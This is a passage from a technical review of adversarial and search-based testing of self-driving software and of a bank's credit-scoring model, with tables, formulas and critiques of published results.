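| Narrow lane | 3.0° | 5.8° | 2.8° | No | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Sharp bend | 12.0° | 5.0° | 7.0° | No | Caught | Caught | Caught |

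The tight tolerance flags both failures but also raises two false alarms, while the loose one raises no false alarms but misses the failure in the narrow lane. No single tolerance would classify all four cases correctly, because the safe change on the wide bend is larger than the unsafe change in the narrow lane. A tester has to decide whether false alarms or missed failures are worse, or use a different tolerance for each type of road.

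DeepTest's results show how much this choice matters. The simple transformations in this table are changes such as blur and brightness, and the combined ones are those the tool selected for coverage.

| λ | Simple | Fog | Rain | Combined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

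The same networks and images produce almost 40,000 failures or fewer than 3,500, depending on how large an error must be to count as a failure. How much the counts fall as this threshold rises is more informative than the totals. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 removes 99% of the rain failures but only 69% of the fog failures. The fog errors were therefore generally much larger, and a developer with limited time should look at them first.

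It is suspicious when the number of inconsistencies doesn't fall as the tolerance rises. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with generated rain, the number for Chauffeur dropped from 710 at a tolerance of 10° to 71 at 40°. For the network Autumn it was 5,279 at both, so every one of those steering outputs had changed by more than 40°. Tian and colleagues give the steering range in Udacity's data as 25° to either side, so 40° is most of the way from full left to full right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier images. But Autumn also calculates the movement between successive images, and a generator that adds rain to each image separately could create false movement between them. If so, the test made the network fail in a way that real rain would not.

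One way to choose a tolerance is to work back from the harm. A car pointing $\theta$ degrees off course at speed $v$ drifts sideways by

$$d = v\,t\,\sin\theta$$

in time $t$. Ul Haq and colleagues' limit of 2.5°, which they set for 30 km/h, would be too loose on a motorway. At 108 km/h, an error of that size moves the car 3.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, roughly the width of a lane, and the limit would have to be 0.7° to keep the drift to a metre. DeepRoad's lowest tolerance was 10°. An error on one image lasts only a fraction of a second, so exceeding the limit once need not be dangerous. A closed-loop test avoids the problem, because its oracle is simply whether the car stays on the road.

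### A benchmark of 32 perturbations

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran both types of test. They collected 38 categories of perturbation from 20 papers, kept 32, and applied those to two driver-assistance systems. For the component-level test they used SegFormer, a network that labels each pixel of an image as road, vehicle and so on. They measured *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area where the prediction and the correct answer agree, divided by the total area they cover together. If the predicted and true road each cover 100 pixels and share 80, the union is 120 pixels and the IoU is 0.67.

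For the system-level test, a version of DAVE-2 controlled the steering and throttle of a simulated car. It drove ten roads at five strengths of each perturbation, 50 runs in all, in Udacity's simulator and again in Donkey Car, a simulator of a small radio-controlled car. These are some of the results, averaged over the five strengths:

| Perturbation | SegFormer, IoU | Runs completed, Udacity | Runs completed, Donkey Car |
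|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Blending two regions of the image | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Artificial snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Stronger colours | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Black zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

No perturbation harmed SegFormer more than impulse noise, which hardly affected the driving. Snow barely harmed SegFormer but stopped the car from finishing most of its runs in one simulator. SegFormer and the driving network do different jobs, so these results don't show how much of the difference comes from testing a component instead of a system. But a developer can't assume that the perturbations most harmful to one network will also be the most harmful to another.

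Every broad category of perturbation exposed weaknesses, as the paper's abstract claims, but not every perturbation within those categories did. The zigzag lines caused no failed run in either simulator, although they made the steering less steady and raised the measured jitter in Udacity from 2.8% to 17.4%.

As well as cars leaving the road, the researchers counted any run that took more than 200 seconds as a failure. In Donkey Car, all 27 failed runs with stronger colours exceeded this time limit, as did 16 of the 17 failed runs with image-compression artefacts in Udacity. DeepTest and DeepRoad check only the steering angle, so they could not have found a car that drives far too slowly.

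Closed-loop testing also limits which perturbations are practical. At 30 images a second, the software has 33 milliseconds to alter each one. The researchers dropped zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds, so the delay could make the car fail even if the blur did not.

### Does retraining on altered images help?

Retraining on altered images seems to help, though how much is uncertain. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch with two-thirds of their fog and rain images and tested it on the rest. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, and it did no worse on the original images. However, the training and test images came from the same drive and filters, so Epoch may only have learned to deal with those filters.

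In a harder test, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave SegFormer one extra round of training on images altered by their perturbations, a method called *data augmentation*, and then tested it on weather rendered by a game engine. Its IoU rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain. The perturbations included a fog filter but no rain filter, so the improvement in rain suggests the network learned something more general than how to handle one effect.

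In clear weather, the IoU rose from 0.663 to 0.718 according to the paper's results table, although its text gives 0.78. This gain suggests that part of the improvement may have come from training on more roads, rather than from the perturbations. The extra images showed a driving scene that was new to SegFormer, and the researchers did not train a comparison version on the same images without perturbations.

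For DAVE-2 they used *continual learning*, in which a network goes on training with data from its own drives. The network drove two new roads while the tool perturbed its camera images. A conventional control program, which knew the exact course of the road, ran alongside and recorded the correct steering and throttle at each moment without controlling the car. After one round of training on these records, DAVE-2 completed more of the test roads in every kind of simulated weather:

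| Weather | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 78% |
| Dawn | 57% | 64% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% |
| Moonlight | 21% | 78% |

The paper's most striking figure, a rise from 5% to 85% under a dark, overcast sky, is probably a misprint. The paper lists seven failures in that condition before retraining, which would make the starting figure 50% if there were 14 test roads. It mentions 15 roads, but 14 fits all the other percentages and failure counts. With so few roads, each one accounts for about seven percentage points, and the improvement in clear weather amounts to two roads.

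Retraining also made the steering less smooth, and jitter in clear weather rose from 2.3% to 5.2%. The researchers measured jitter only on completed runs, so the later average includes roads that the original network could not finish, which may be harder to drive smoothly. Comparing the two versions on the roads that both completed could settle this.

### Effects that move during the drive

A raindrop on a lens stays in view and slides slowly across it, so a filter that treats each image separately imitates rain poorly. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes an expanded version of the software behind the 2025 benchmark. The software contains more than 30 still perturbations and adds effects that change during a drive. Some are video clips of rain, snow, smoke, birds or glare laid over the camera images. Others are simulated drops and flakes that stick to the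 lens and drift. The software keeps each effect continuous from one image to the next, so the drops do not flicker.

PerturbationDrive can also calculate which parts of an image influence the network most, such as the lane markings, and alter only those. Effects placed this way are closer to adversarial examples than to natural corruptions, because real raindrops, for example, don't always land on the lane markings.

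The strength scale differs between static and moving effects. For static effects, three people independently set the maximum by checking whether they could still read the scene, as in the benchmark. For moving effects, the scale changes only opacity, from 20% to 100%. Level 5 blur and level 5 smoke are therefore not equally difficult for a human.

The tool also generates roads. To rank the effects, the researchers used ten roads, each made of eight 25-metre segments with angles of up to 35° between them. They first confirmed that the network could finish every road with unaltered images. Without that check, a failure might have come from a bend too sharp for the network in any weather.

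In its simplest mode, PerturbationDrive starts each effect at the lowest strength and raises the strength until the car fails, then moves on to the next effect. This gives the lowest strength at which each effect causes a failure, which is easier to compare between two versions of a network than a count of failures. Testing thirty effects on ten roads would take between 300 and 1,500 drives, depending on how early the failures come. Another mode searches over roads and effects together, similar to how the scenario searches in the next section vary traffic. The tool records the settings and the car's movements, so a developer can replay a failure and check whether two failures have the same cause. Leonhard and colleagues do not report whether moving effects expose more failures than still ones.

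### Weather and places from diffusion models

Neither Lambertenghi and colleagues' benchmark nor PerturbationDrive's standard set includes image generators. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded older generators because these either worked only on scenes like those in their training data or produced unrealistic textures and colours. Newer generators, such as *diffusion models*, are more flexible. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains, and a written description can guide the result.

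*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of using diffusion models to alter images from Udacity's simulator. The first edits the whole image according to a written instruction. The second, called inpainting, repaints only selected areas. The third adds a refinement stage to inpainting, guided by the outlines in the image, which should help keep the shape of the road intact.

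To avoid invalid tests, the researchers removed every *domain* (a type of weather or location, for example) that would change the correct driving action. They kept 52 domains in six categories. Whether a domain passes this filter depends on what the network controls. Snow does not change the steering angle a bend requires, so it is a fair test of a network that only steers. But a careful driver would slow down in snow, so slowing down might be correct for a network that also controls the throttle.

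They then measured how unfamiliar each domain was by running 2,000 generated images per domain through an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. Its reconstructions are less accurate for images that differ more from its training data, so a larger error indicates that a domain is further from what the driving network has seen. Testers can use this to start with slightly unusual conditions and move on to very unusual ones. The error doesn't show whether an image is valid, because a snowy road and a picture with no road may both produce a large error.

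Speed is an obstacle to using these models in a live simulation. The researchers set theirs to take 30 steps per image. At PerturbationDrive's rate of 30 images a second, each step would have to finish in about one millisecond, unless the simulator waits for every image.

After unsuitable domains are removed, individual images can still be faulty, since a generator can bend a lane marking or paint over it. A tester could run a network such as SegFormer on the image before and after the change and reject the pair if the road has moved. But SegFormer's IoU fell from 0.66 to 0.37 in rendered fog, so this check could reject valid foggy images because the network can't find the road in them.

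## How do automated searches find dangerous driving scenarios, and do the failures carry over to the road?

A scenario search changes the traffic around the car rather than its camera images. A program generates situations, runs the driving software through them in a simulator, and uses each result to choose more dangerous ones. These searches can find hundreds of failures in a few hours, though most are repeats of a few types. It is much less certain that the failures carry over to the road, because even switching to another simulator often changes whether a scenario ends in a failure.

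### Scenarios as numbers

A *scenario* describes how a drive begins and what the other road users do during it. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) describes a car cutting into the lane ahead with four numbers: the tested car's target speed, the distance at which the other car starts to move over, how long the lane change takes, and the difference in speed between the two cars. If each number could take 20 values, there would be 160,000 scenarios. A test in the paper's detailed simulator takes about 28 seconds on average, so running them all would take almost 53 days.

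Longer manoeuvres take more numbers to describe. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each car other than the one being tested a speed and an action (go straight, move left or move right) for every second of the scenario. Over ten seconds, one car has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible sequences of actions, and two cars have about 3.5 billion combinations, even before the speeds vary. A tester therefore needs a way to tell which scenarios are worth developing.

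### A fitness function

Search programs rank scenarios with a *fitness function*, a formula that gives a higher score to a run that came closer to a failure. Many use *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{tested}} - v_{\text{other}}}$$

The fitness can then be the negative of the smallest TTC during the run, so that a shorter time scores higher. Here are four invented cut-ins in front of a tested car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). For simplicity, the smallest TTC comes at the moment of the cut-in.

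| Scenario | Gap | Other car's speed | TTC | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 m | 20 m/s | 6 s | −6 |
| B | 15 m | 20 m/s | 3 s | −3 |
| C | 20 m | 15 m/s | 2 s | −2 |
| D | 10 m | 24 m/s | 10 s | −10 |

B and C score highest. Combining B's gap with C's speed gives a new scenario with a TTC of 15/10, or 1.5 seconds, which is more dangerous than either. Reducing the gap to 12 metres lowers the TTC to 1.2 seconds. Sorokin and colleagues count a cut-in as a failure when the TTC falls below 0.5 seconds.

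Scenario D shows a weakness of this measure. It has the lowest score because the two cars travel at almost the same speed, but the tested car is only 0.4 seconds behind the car ahead and could not react if that car braked hard. A search that used TTC alone would discard D, so it makes sense to measure the distance as well.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search repeats the step from B and C many times:

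1. Create a first generation of scenarios at random.
2. Run each one in the simulator and calculate its fitness.
3. Select parents, favouring the most dangerous scenarios.
4. Combine the numbers of two parents and alter some of the results slightly at random.
5. Run the new scenarios, keep the best, and return to step 3 until the time runs out.

A separate test oracle decides which runs count as failures.

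Once the procedure has found one way to come close to a crash, it tends to keep producing variations on that scenario. Chen and colleagues observed this in *AV-FUZZER*, a well-known search tool from 2020. Most of the collisions it found over 100 consecutive runs were of the same type.

Their own method delays the search for crashes. It first looks for scenarios with as many *conflicts* as possible, where a conflict means that the tested car and another vehicle reach the same place within three seconds of each other. Conflicts are much more common than crashes and come in more varieties. The second stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into collisions, for example by making a car that arrives too early slow down. If there are $N$ conflicts with time differences $\Delta t_i$, the fitness in this stage is

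$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(3 - \Delta t_i) + (3 - \Delta t_{\min})$$

For time differences of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 seconds, the average in the first part is 1.5 and the second part is 2.5, so $F$ is 4. Cutting the shortest difference by 0.3 seconds raises $F$ to 4.4, while cutting the longest by the same amount raises it only to 4.1. The search therefore concentrates on the conflict closest to a crash.

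### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs until it misbehaves. Testers of ordinary software often guide it by code coverage, but Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *DriveFuzz*, found that driving software soon runs nearly all the code it is going to run, however far the testing has got. They guide their tool by how badly the car drives instead. It alters the route, the weather, the other road users and invisible slippery patches, and gives each run without a failure the score

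$$\text{score} = -\left(\text{harsh events} + \frac{c}{d_{\min}}\right)$$

Harsh events include hard braking, hard acceleration, hard turns and loss of grip. The smallest distance to another road user is $d_{\min}$, and $c$ is a weight that the tester sets. With $c = 1$, a run with three harsh events and a smallest distance of 2 metres scores −3.5. The tool then alters the scenario with the lowest score. Counting harsh events means the search can find failures with no other vehicle nearby, such as skidding on ice, which a search based on the distance between cars would not favour.

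Evolutionary search and fuzzing overlap, and many tools combine them. AV-FUZZER, for example, uses evolutionary search to find a promising area and a fuzzer to explore it.

### Reinforcement learning and adaptive stress testing

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results. In scenario testing, the program usually controls another car. At each moment, it receives the positions and speeds of the vehicles and chooses an action, such as braking or changing lanes. The simulator then advances the scene, and the program receives a reward if the tested car has come closer to a failure. Over many runs, it learns which actions lead to failures. A trained program can respond to what the tested car does, unlike a fixed list of speeds.

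With no other restriction, the program will learn to ram the tested car. *Adaptive stress testing* discourages this by reducing the reward for unlikely actions. If an ordinary driver brakes hard in 1% of seconds, and those seconds are independent, a crash that requires one second of hard braking has a probability of 0.01, while one that requires three has a probability of 0.000001. The method gives the first crash a higher reward because it is 10,000 times as likely. It therefore searches for the most plausible route to a failure, if its model of ordinary drivers is accurate.

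### Campaigns on Apollo and Autoware

Most published campaigns test Baidu's Apollo or Autoware, an open-source driving system. Kim and colleagues report that Autoware qualified to run driverless vehicles on public roads in Japan in 2017. These campaigns therefore belong in the third grade of evidence, though a public version may differ from the software a company runs in its own vehicles.

Kim and colleagues ran Autoware in the CARLA simulator, along with a simpler driving program that comes with CARLA. In about a week, they found 17 new bugs in Autoware and 13 in the simpler program. Autoware's developers had confirmed eight of the 17 by publication, and the others were still under review.

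One of the 17 bugs came from two parts of Autoware's software. The perception software measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and the planning software also ignored the car's size. This made no difference on a straight road, but on a turn the corner of the bumper hit an obstacle that the software had detected correctly. The collision happened only when the obstacle was between 14.60 and 15.26 metres from the starting position, a 66-centimetre window that a tester placing the obstacle by hand could easily have missed.

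Chen and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL, another simulator, on a straight road with two other cars. They ran each method three times, with 1,600 simulations per run. MOSAT is an earlier search tool that combines several simple manoeuvres into larger ones.

| Method | Average collisions | Average collision types | Simulations until the first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-FUZZER | 302 | 5 | 13 |
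| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |
| Two-stage search | 310 | 11 | 12 |

AV-FUZZER found almost as many collisions as the two-stage search, but fewer than half as many types. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of their search that skipped the first stage and used random changes instead of targeted ones in the second. This version found only 123 collisions, but they fell into four types, one fewer than AV-FUZZER found.

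The best method also depends on the time available. MOSAT found its first collision soonest, so a developer with only an hour might prefer it. On the full map, Chen and colleagues compared their method with Legend, which starts from written reports of real accidents. Legend found its first collision after 11 simulations, compared with 20 for their method, but it found 11 types of collision in total, while theirs found 13.

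Guided searches can find more violations than random testing, but they don't always. *BehAVExplor* (2023) reports 12-hour tests of Apollo in four scenarios, each repeated five times. Its method found between 7.7% and 38.2% more distinct violations than the best alternative. In one scenario, that alternative was random testing, which beat the guided search AV-FUZZER.

Searches can also look for violations of traffic law. *LawBreaker* (2022) describes a language for writing traffic laws so that a computer can check them, and compares 420 guided tests with 420 random ones in each of four runs. The guided tests did better on both versions of Apollo. Apollo 6.0 broke more laws than Apollo 5.0 because it tended to drive more aggressively, so an update can make a car break more laws. *LawBreaker* reports 14 violations of Chinese traffic law and 173 test cases that caused accidents.

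### Metamorphic tests of complete driving software

A search needs an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether the system failed. Collisions are easy to recognise, but other mistakes are harder to define, such as following a car too closely or overlooking an object that happens not to matter in that test. Metamorphic relations can help with these mistakes, as they do with altered images.

*Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* describes how Zhou and Sun combined metamorphic testing with fuzzing to test Apollo's lidar perception. They altered the lidar data and compared what Apollo detected with its results for the original data. For example, adding a few points outside the road should not make the software miss a vehicle on the road. They found previously unknown bugs in Apollo's object detection and reported them eight days before the fatal Uber crash in Arizona.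 Uber's car did not run Apollo, so the bugs did not cause that crash.

A framework called SMART introduced *sequential* metamorphic tests, which compare altered inputs with one another as well as with the original. For example, a steering model may respond correctly when a car appears ahead but differently to a red car than to a blue one. Comparing each car only with an empty road could miss this difference. According to Liu and colleagues, sequential tests of Autoware revealed dangerous flaws in how it keeps a safe distance.

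### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

In Chen and colleagues' campaign, 310 of 1,600 simulations (19%) ended in a collision. The search deliberately looked for dangerous scenarios, so Apollo would not necessarily crash in 19% of such encounters in traffic. Nobody can correct the figure for this afterwards, because the search chose scenarios based on earlier results and without known probabilities.

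*Importance sampling* solves this by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, but with a known probability, and then reducing the weight of each result accordingly:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the estimated failure rate and $N$ is the number of tests. $I(x_i)$ is 1 if scenario $x_i$ ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. $p(x_i)$ is the probability of the scenario in real traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test.

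Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a very close cut-in, but the tester makes it half of all tests. Each failure in a close cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 25 of 1,000 tests fail, all of them close cut-ins, the estimated rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{25 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.000005$$

or one failure in 200,000 encounters. With ordinary traffic, the tester would need about five million encounters to see 25 failures.

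A single failure where the tester did not expect one can change the estimate greatly. In this example, an ordinary encounter has a weight of about 2 because it appears half as often in the test as in real traffic. One failure in such an encounter would raise the estimate by a factor of about 400, from 0.000005 to about 0.002. The estimate also depends on the assumed close cut-in rate of one in 10,000. If close cut-ins are twice as common as that, the true failure rate is twice the estimate.

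The best-known application is a 2023 study in *Nature* by Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding cars, and removed uneventful moments from the training data so the program learned mainly from the rare dangerous ones. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. They reported that their method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. This would make the billions of test hours in Koopman's calculation much more manageable, provided that the model of real traffic is accurate. *SimFusion*, published three years later, makes failures faster to find but does not estimate how often they would occur.

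### Altering recorded drives

Vehicle developers also build tests from recordings of real drives, so the traffic in them reflects how people actually behave. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods with industry practitioners, suggests that automated search is not yet easy to apply to such recordings. The practitioners found a fuzzer called AutoFuzz promising. But many of their scenarios were still recordings that they could not fully search or modify, and their tools did not yet support changing scenarios freely on a large scale.

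Recorded drives are hard to alter because the other cars don't react. Suppose a car followed 20 metres behind the recorded vehicle, both travelling at 25 metres per second. In the test, new software slows the vehicle to 20 metres per second. The car behind continues as recorded and hits it four seconds later, though a real driver would have slowed down. Developers can replace the car behind with a simulated one that reacts, but the test then depends on how realistically it drives. The same applies when an AI model generates the whole world, including all the traffic.

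### Unavoidable crashes and misplaced blame

A search that is rewarded for finding crashes will readily find unavoidable ones. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, braking alone takes almost 14 metres at a deceleration of 7 m/s², so the collision isn't evidence of a software fault. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoid this problem by starting tests only from situations in which the vehicle can drive safely, given its braking and acceleration. They still found major defects in Apollo, Autoware and the driving programs that come with CARLA and LGSVL, which is strong evidence that these systems' failures aren't just a result of unfair tests.

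Even when a crash is avoidable, the other driver may be at fault. Four of the 30 bugs that Kim and colleagues found in driving software are failures to avoid a reckless vehicle approaching from the side or from behind. In each case, the software detected the vehicle but had no function for evading it. Reporting the missing function is reasonable because a careful human might have moved out of the way, but a court would probably blame the other driver. Their collision oracle cannot determine who was at fault. They checked it by having another vehicle rear-end the tested car 100 times, and it correctly recorded every collision.

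DoppelTest addresses this problem by running the software under test in every car in the scenario, so at least one copy of it is responsible for any violation. The drawback is that the software is never tested against drivers who behave differently from it, as human drivers routinely do.

The test setup can also cause failures. *ViSTA* (2021) lists cases in which Apollo did not react to traffic cones in its path. The researchers had bypassed Apollo's perception software and passed information about objects directly to the later stages, but that information did not include the cones, so these failures are not evidence of a weakness in Apollo. In another case, Apollo ignored a car coming out of a car park that was missing from the map. This may be a real weakness, because the maps that vehicles use on the road also have gaps.

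### Failures that do not repeat

Sometimes the simulator itself fails. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, Autoware turned left at a junction, drifted off its path and hit a building. The team found from the records that Autoware had correctly steered further and further left, but CARLA had not applied the commands properly. They also found that CARLA occasionally gave inconsistent results. CARLA's developers confirmed both bugs.

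One passing rerun is therefore not enough to dismiss a failure. If a scenario causes a crash in 20% of runs, the chance that five reruns all pass is $0.8^5$, or 33%. Reporting how many reruns failed is more useful than calling a failure reproducible or not. *SimADFuzz* (2024) reports 32 more distinct violations than other fuzzers found, including four reproducible collisions, but it is unclear how often the other 28 would recur.

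Leonhard and colleagues fix PerturbationDrive's random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, so that the tool generates the same scenarios each time. A fixed seed cannot prevent small timing differences inside the driving software, which may determine whether a car brakes just before or just after another one cuts in.

### Counting distinct failures

Duplicates inflate the results of scenario searches too. *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2024) describes a method that generated 1,000 scenarios from traffic videos. On average, 167 exposed a violation by Apollo, but the researchers sorted these violations into only ten types. In a six-hour test of Autoware, Kim and colleagues' tool found an average of 19 failures with its driving score as a guide and 10 without it, but the 19 all came from the same three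 bugs.

Studies also define distinct failures differently. Chen and colleagues group collisions by the vehicles' paths and manoeuvres, while Kim and colleagues trace each failure to its cause in the software. A count of 11 collision types can't be compared with a count of 17 bugs, because one bug can cause several types of collision and different bugs can cause collisions that look identical.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) presents a tool that automatically locates the cause of a driving violation, which is slow to trace by hand. To find realistic bugs for evaluating the tool, the researchers searched 9,711 accepted changes to Apollo's code for fixes related to driving violations. These bugs make a better test than invented ones because each had got past Apollo's developers at least once.

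Near-duplicate scenarios can help a developer check a repair, because the repaired car may pass the original scenario only by arriving half a second later and missing the problem. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) turns one failure into a family of tests with different weather, routes or vehicle positions but the same underlying conflict. A language model proposes the variations, and fixed rules turn them into scenarios. If the car passes them all, the developer has better reason to believe the repair worked.

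### From one simulator to another, and to the road

To test whether failures carry over between simulators, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple, fast simulator and a detailed one. The driving software was either Autoware Mini, a smaller version of Autoware, or FrenetiX, which plans a car's path. For Autoware Mini, the simple simulator supplied the true positions of obstacles, while in the detailed one the software had to find them with a simulated lidar.

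The two simulators agreed on the outcome in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other. The paper's text gives the higher figure for Autoware Mini, but the error rates in a footnote fit only if that figure belongs to FrenetiX. Most of this agreement was on scenarios that were safe in both simulators, and only 1.7% of all scenarios ended in failure in both. According to the same footnote, 11% of the detailed simulator's failures for one system also occurred in the simple simulator, compared with 25% for the other.

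The choice of simulator can greatly affect how many failures a search finds. In the cut-in scenario, a search in the simple simulator ran an average of 612 tests in two and a half hours and found no failures that could be reproduced in the detailed simulator. A search in the detailed simulator ran about half as many tests and found 129 failures.

SimFusion combines the simple and detailed simulators by predicting, for each new scenario, whether their results will agree. It uses the simple one if they probably will and the detailed one otherwise. In the same two and a half hours, it found 177 confirmed failures. Its predictions are sometimes wrong. When the researchers reran a sample of pedestrian scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one.

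Even a detailed simulator differs from a real road. To measure how well failures carry over, a tester would have to run the same scenarios in simulation and with a real car on a track. Suppose 20 of 100 scenarios fail in simulation, and 12 of those also fail on the track, as do four that passed in simulation. Then 60% of the simulated failures carry over, but the simulation missed a quarter of the 16 track failures. A developer needs both figures to judge how much effort goes into false alarms and how many dangers remain undetected.

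The campaigns on Apollo and Autoware do not provide these figures. Kim and colleagues left tests with a real vehicle to future work. Developers confirmed that eight of the bugs exist in Autoware's code, which a crash in a simulator cannot prove by itself. Their confirmation does not show how a car with those bugs would behave in traffic. Both systems in the SimFusion experiments also drive real research vehicles (Autoware Mini drives a Lexus in Tartu, and FrenetiX drives a Volkswagen van in Munich), so the same scenarios could be tried on a track.

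## What did altered applications and transactions reveal in credit and fraud systems at work?

Altered applications and transactions have got past financial models that companies use, though much less often than research models. Most of the evidence comes from an overdraft model at the bank BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg and an undisclosed fraud-detection system that researchers at Sony tested. The results depend heavily on which changes count as possible, because bank records must meet constraints that don't apply to pictures of road signs.

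### The overdraft model at BGL BNP Paribas

When a customer of BGL BNP Paribas makes a payment larger than the account balance, the bank's payment software queries a scoring system to determine whether to allow the overdraft. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) worked with the bank's data science team to test this system in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*. The system gathers information from about a dozen sources and describes each request with 46 features. Its model is a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees, here 500. It had processed more than 400,000 requests over 30 months.

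The system approves safe requests automatically and refers the others to an employee, who can overrule the suggested rejection. The bank later checks whether the customer repaid on time. For rejected requests, it estimates from the customer's later transactions whether they would have repaid, which a lender cannot do for an applicant who goes elsewhere. The model was right on 80% of unaltered requests held back from training, compared with 99% of its training data.

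The tests appear to have run offline, since the researchers used past requests on a server inside the bank and do not describe sending any altered request through the payment system. This puts the study in the third grade of evidence.

### Records that cannot exist

An attacker could change only 16 of the 46 features. The other 30 included information the bank controls, such as a risk level it assigns to the customer, and totals its software calculates from past activity. The 16 features also had to obey rules. A confidentiality agreement prevented Ghamizi and colleagues from publishing the real features, but they give similar examples. The payment must exceed the account balance, or there is no overdraft. A risk level on a scale from 1 to 10 must be a whole number, and the debt ratio must match repayments and income.

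The first attack, an existing method for decision trees adapted to the random forest, changed the model's decision in 74.86% of cases, but every altered record broke at least one rule, so none was usable. Two attacks designed for neural networks, prepared on a surrogate model, had apparent success rates of 17% and 80% but also produced no valid records.

Small changes could invalidate a financial record just as large ones could. An image is still valid after a slight change to a few pixels, but the fields in a financial record have to agree with each other. Suppose a customer earns $4,000 a month and repays $1,200, a ratio of 0.30. If an attack lowers only the ratio to 0.29, the record becomes impossible, because a ratio of 0.29 would require repayments of $1,160 or an income of about $4,138. Ordinary software could reject the record with one line of arithmetic before the model scored it.

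The zero is weak evidence that the model was robust, because the attacks had not looked for valid records. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, found a similar gap on public loan data. Discarding invalid cases after the attack left an average of 3.7 successes, while building the rules into the attack produced 2,832.3.

### How CoEvA2 balances four aims

Ghamizi and colleagues then built CoEvA2, an evolutionary search like those that look for dangerous traffic scenarios. It starts from a request that the model correctly rejected and works with 40 variants at a time, changing only the 16 available features. To rank the variants $x$, it uses the formula

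$$\text{fitness}(x) = 2\,p(x) + d(x) + 100\,\frac{1}{a(x)} + 1000\,r(x)$$

where a lower value is better. The model's estimated probability that the request belongs in the rejected class is $p$, and $d$ is the size of the change from the original. The overdraft amount is $a$, so $1/a$ shrinks as the amount grows. The last term, $r$, measures how far the variant is from satisfying the rules, averaged over all of them.

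The researchers chose the weights with the bank to reflect its priorities. Here are three invented variants of one request, with $1/a$ on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Variant | $p$ | $d$ | $1/a$ | $r$ | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.58 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 11.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 6.10 |

B ranks last because it slightly breaks a rule, even though the model scores it as the safest and it is the closest to the original. C follows the rules but is for only a fifth of the money, so A ranks first.

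The search keeps invalid variants because a rule-breaking variant may be one step from a valid one. In the successful cases, the variants satisfied the rules after about 100 generations and, within 200, reached the largest overdraft the system allowed.

The researchers removed some of the four aims to test whether all of them were necessary. The table shows the share of 4,000 starting requests for which each version found at least one suitable variant.

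| Aims in the search | Obeys the rules | Approved by the model | Both | Both, and over 1,000 currency units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| All except size of change | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| All except overdraft amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| Rules only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |

Surprisingly, the search optimized only to meet the rules never met them. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that it moved too far from the original request, which had met them all. Keeping the change small keeps the search near a record known to be possible.

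### What the 8.45% measures

The success rate of 8.45% counts only overdrafts above 1,000 currency units, the level the researchers considered relevant. Including smaller overdrafts raises the rate for the same search to 17.2%. The higher figure is more relevant to a bank that worries about many small losses.

CoEvA2 produced more than 13,000 valid examples from only about 340 original requests. (The paper gives 341 in one place, but 8.45% of 4,000 is 338.) The search keeps 40 variants of each request, and 338 times 40 is 13,520, so most of the examples are probably near-copies, as in some of the driving tests.

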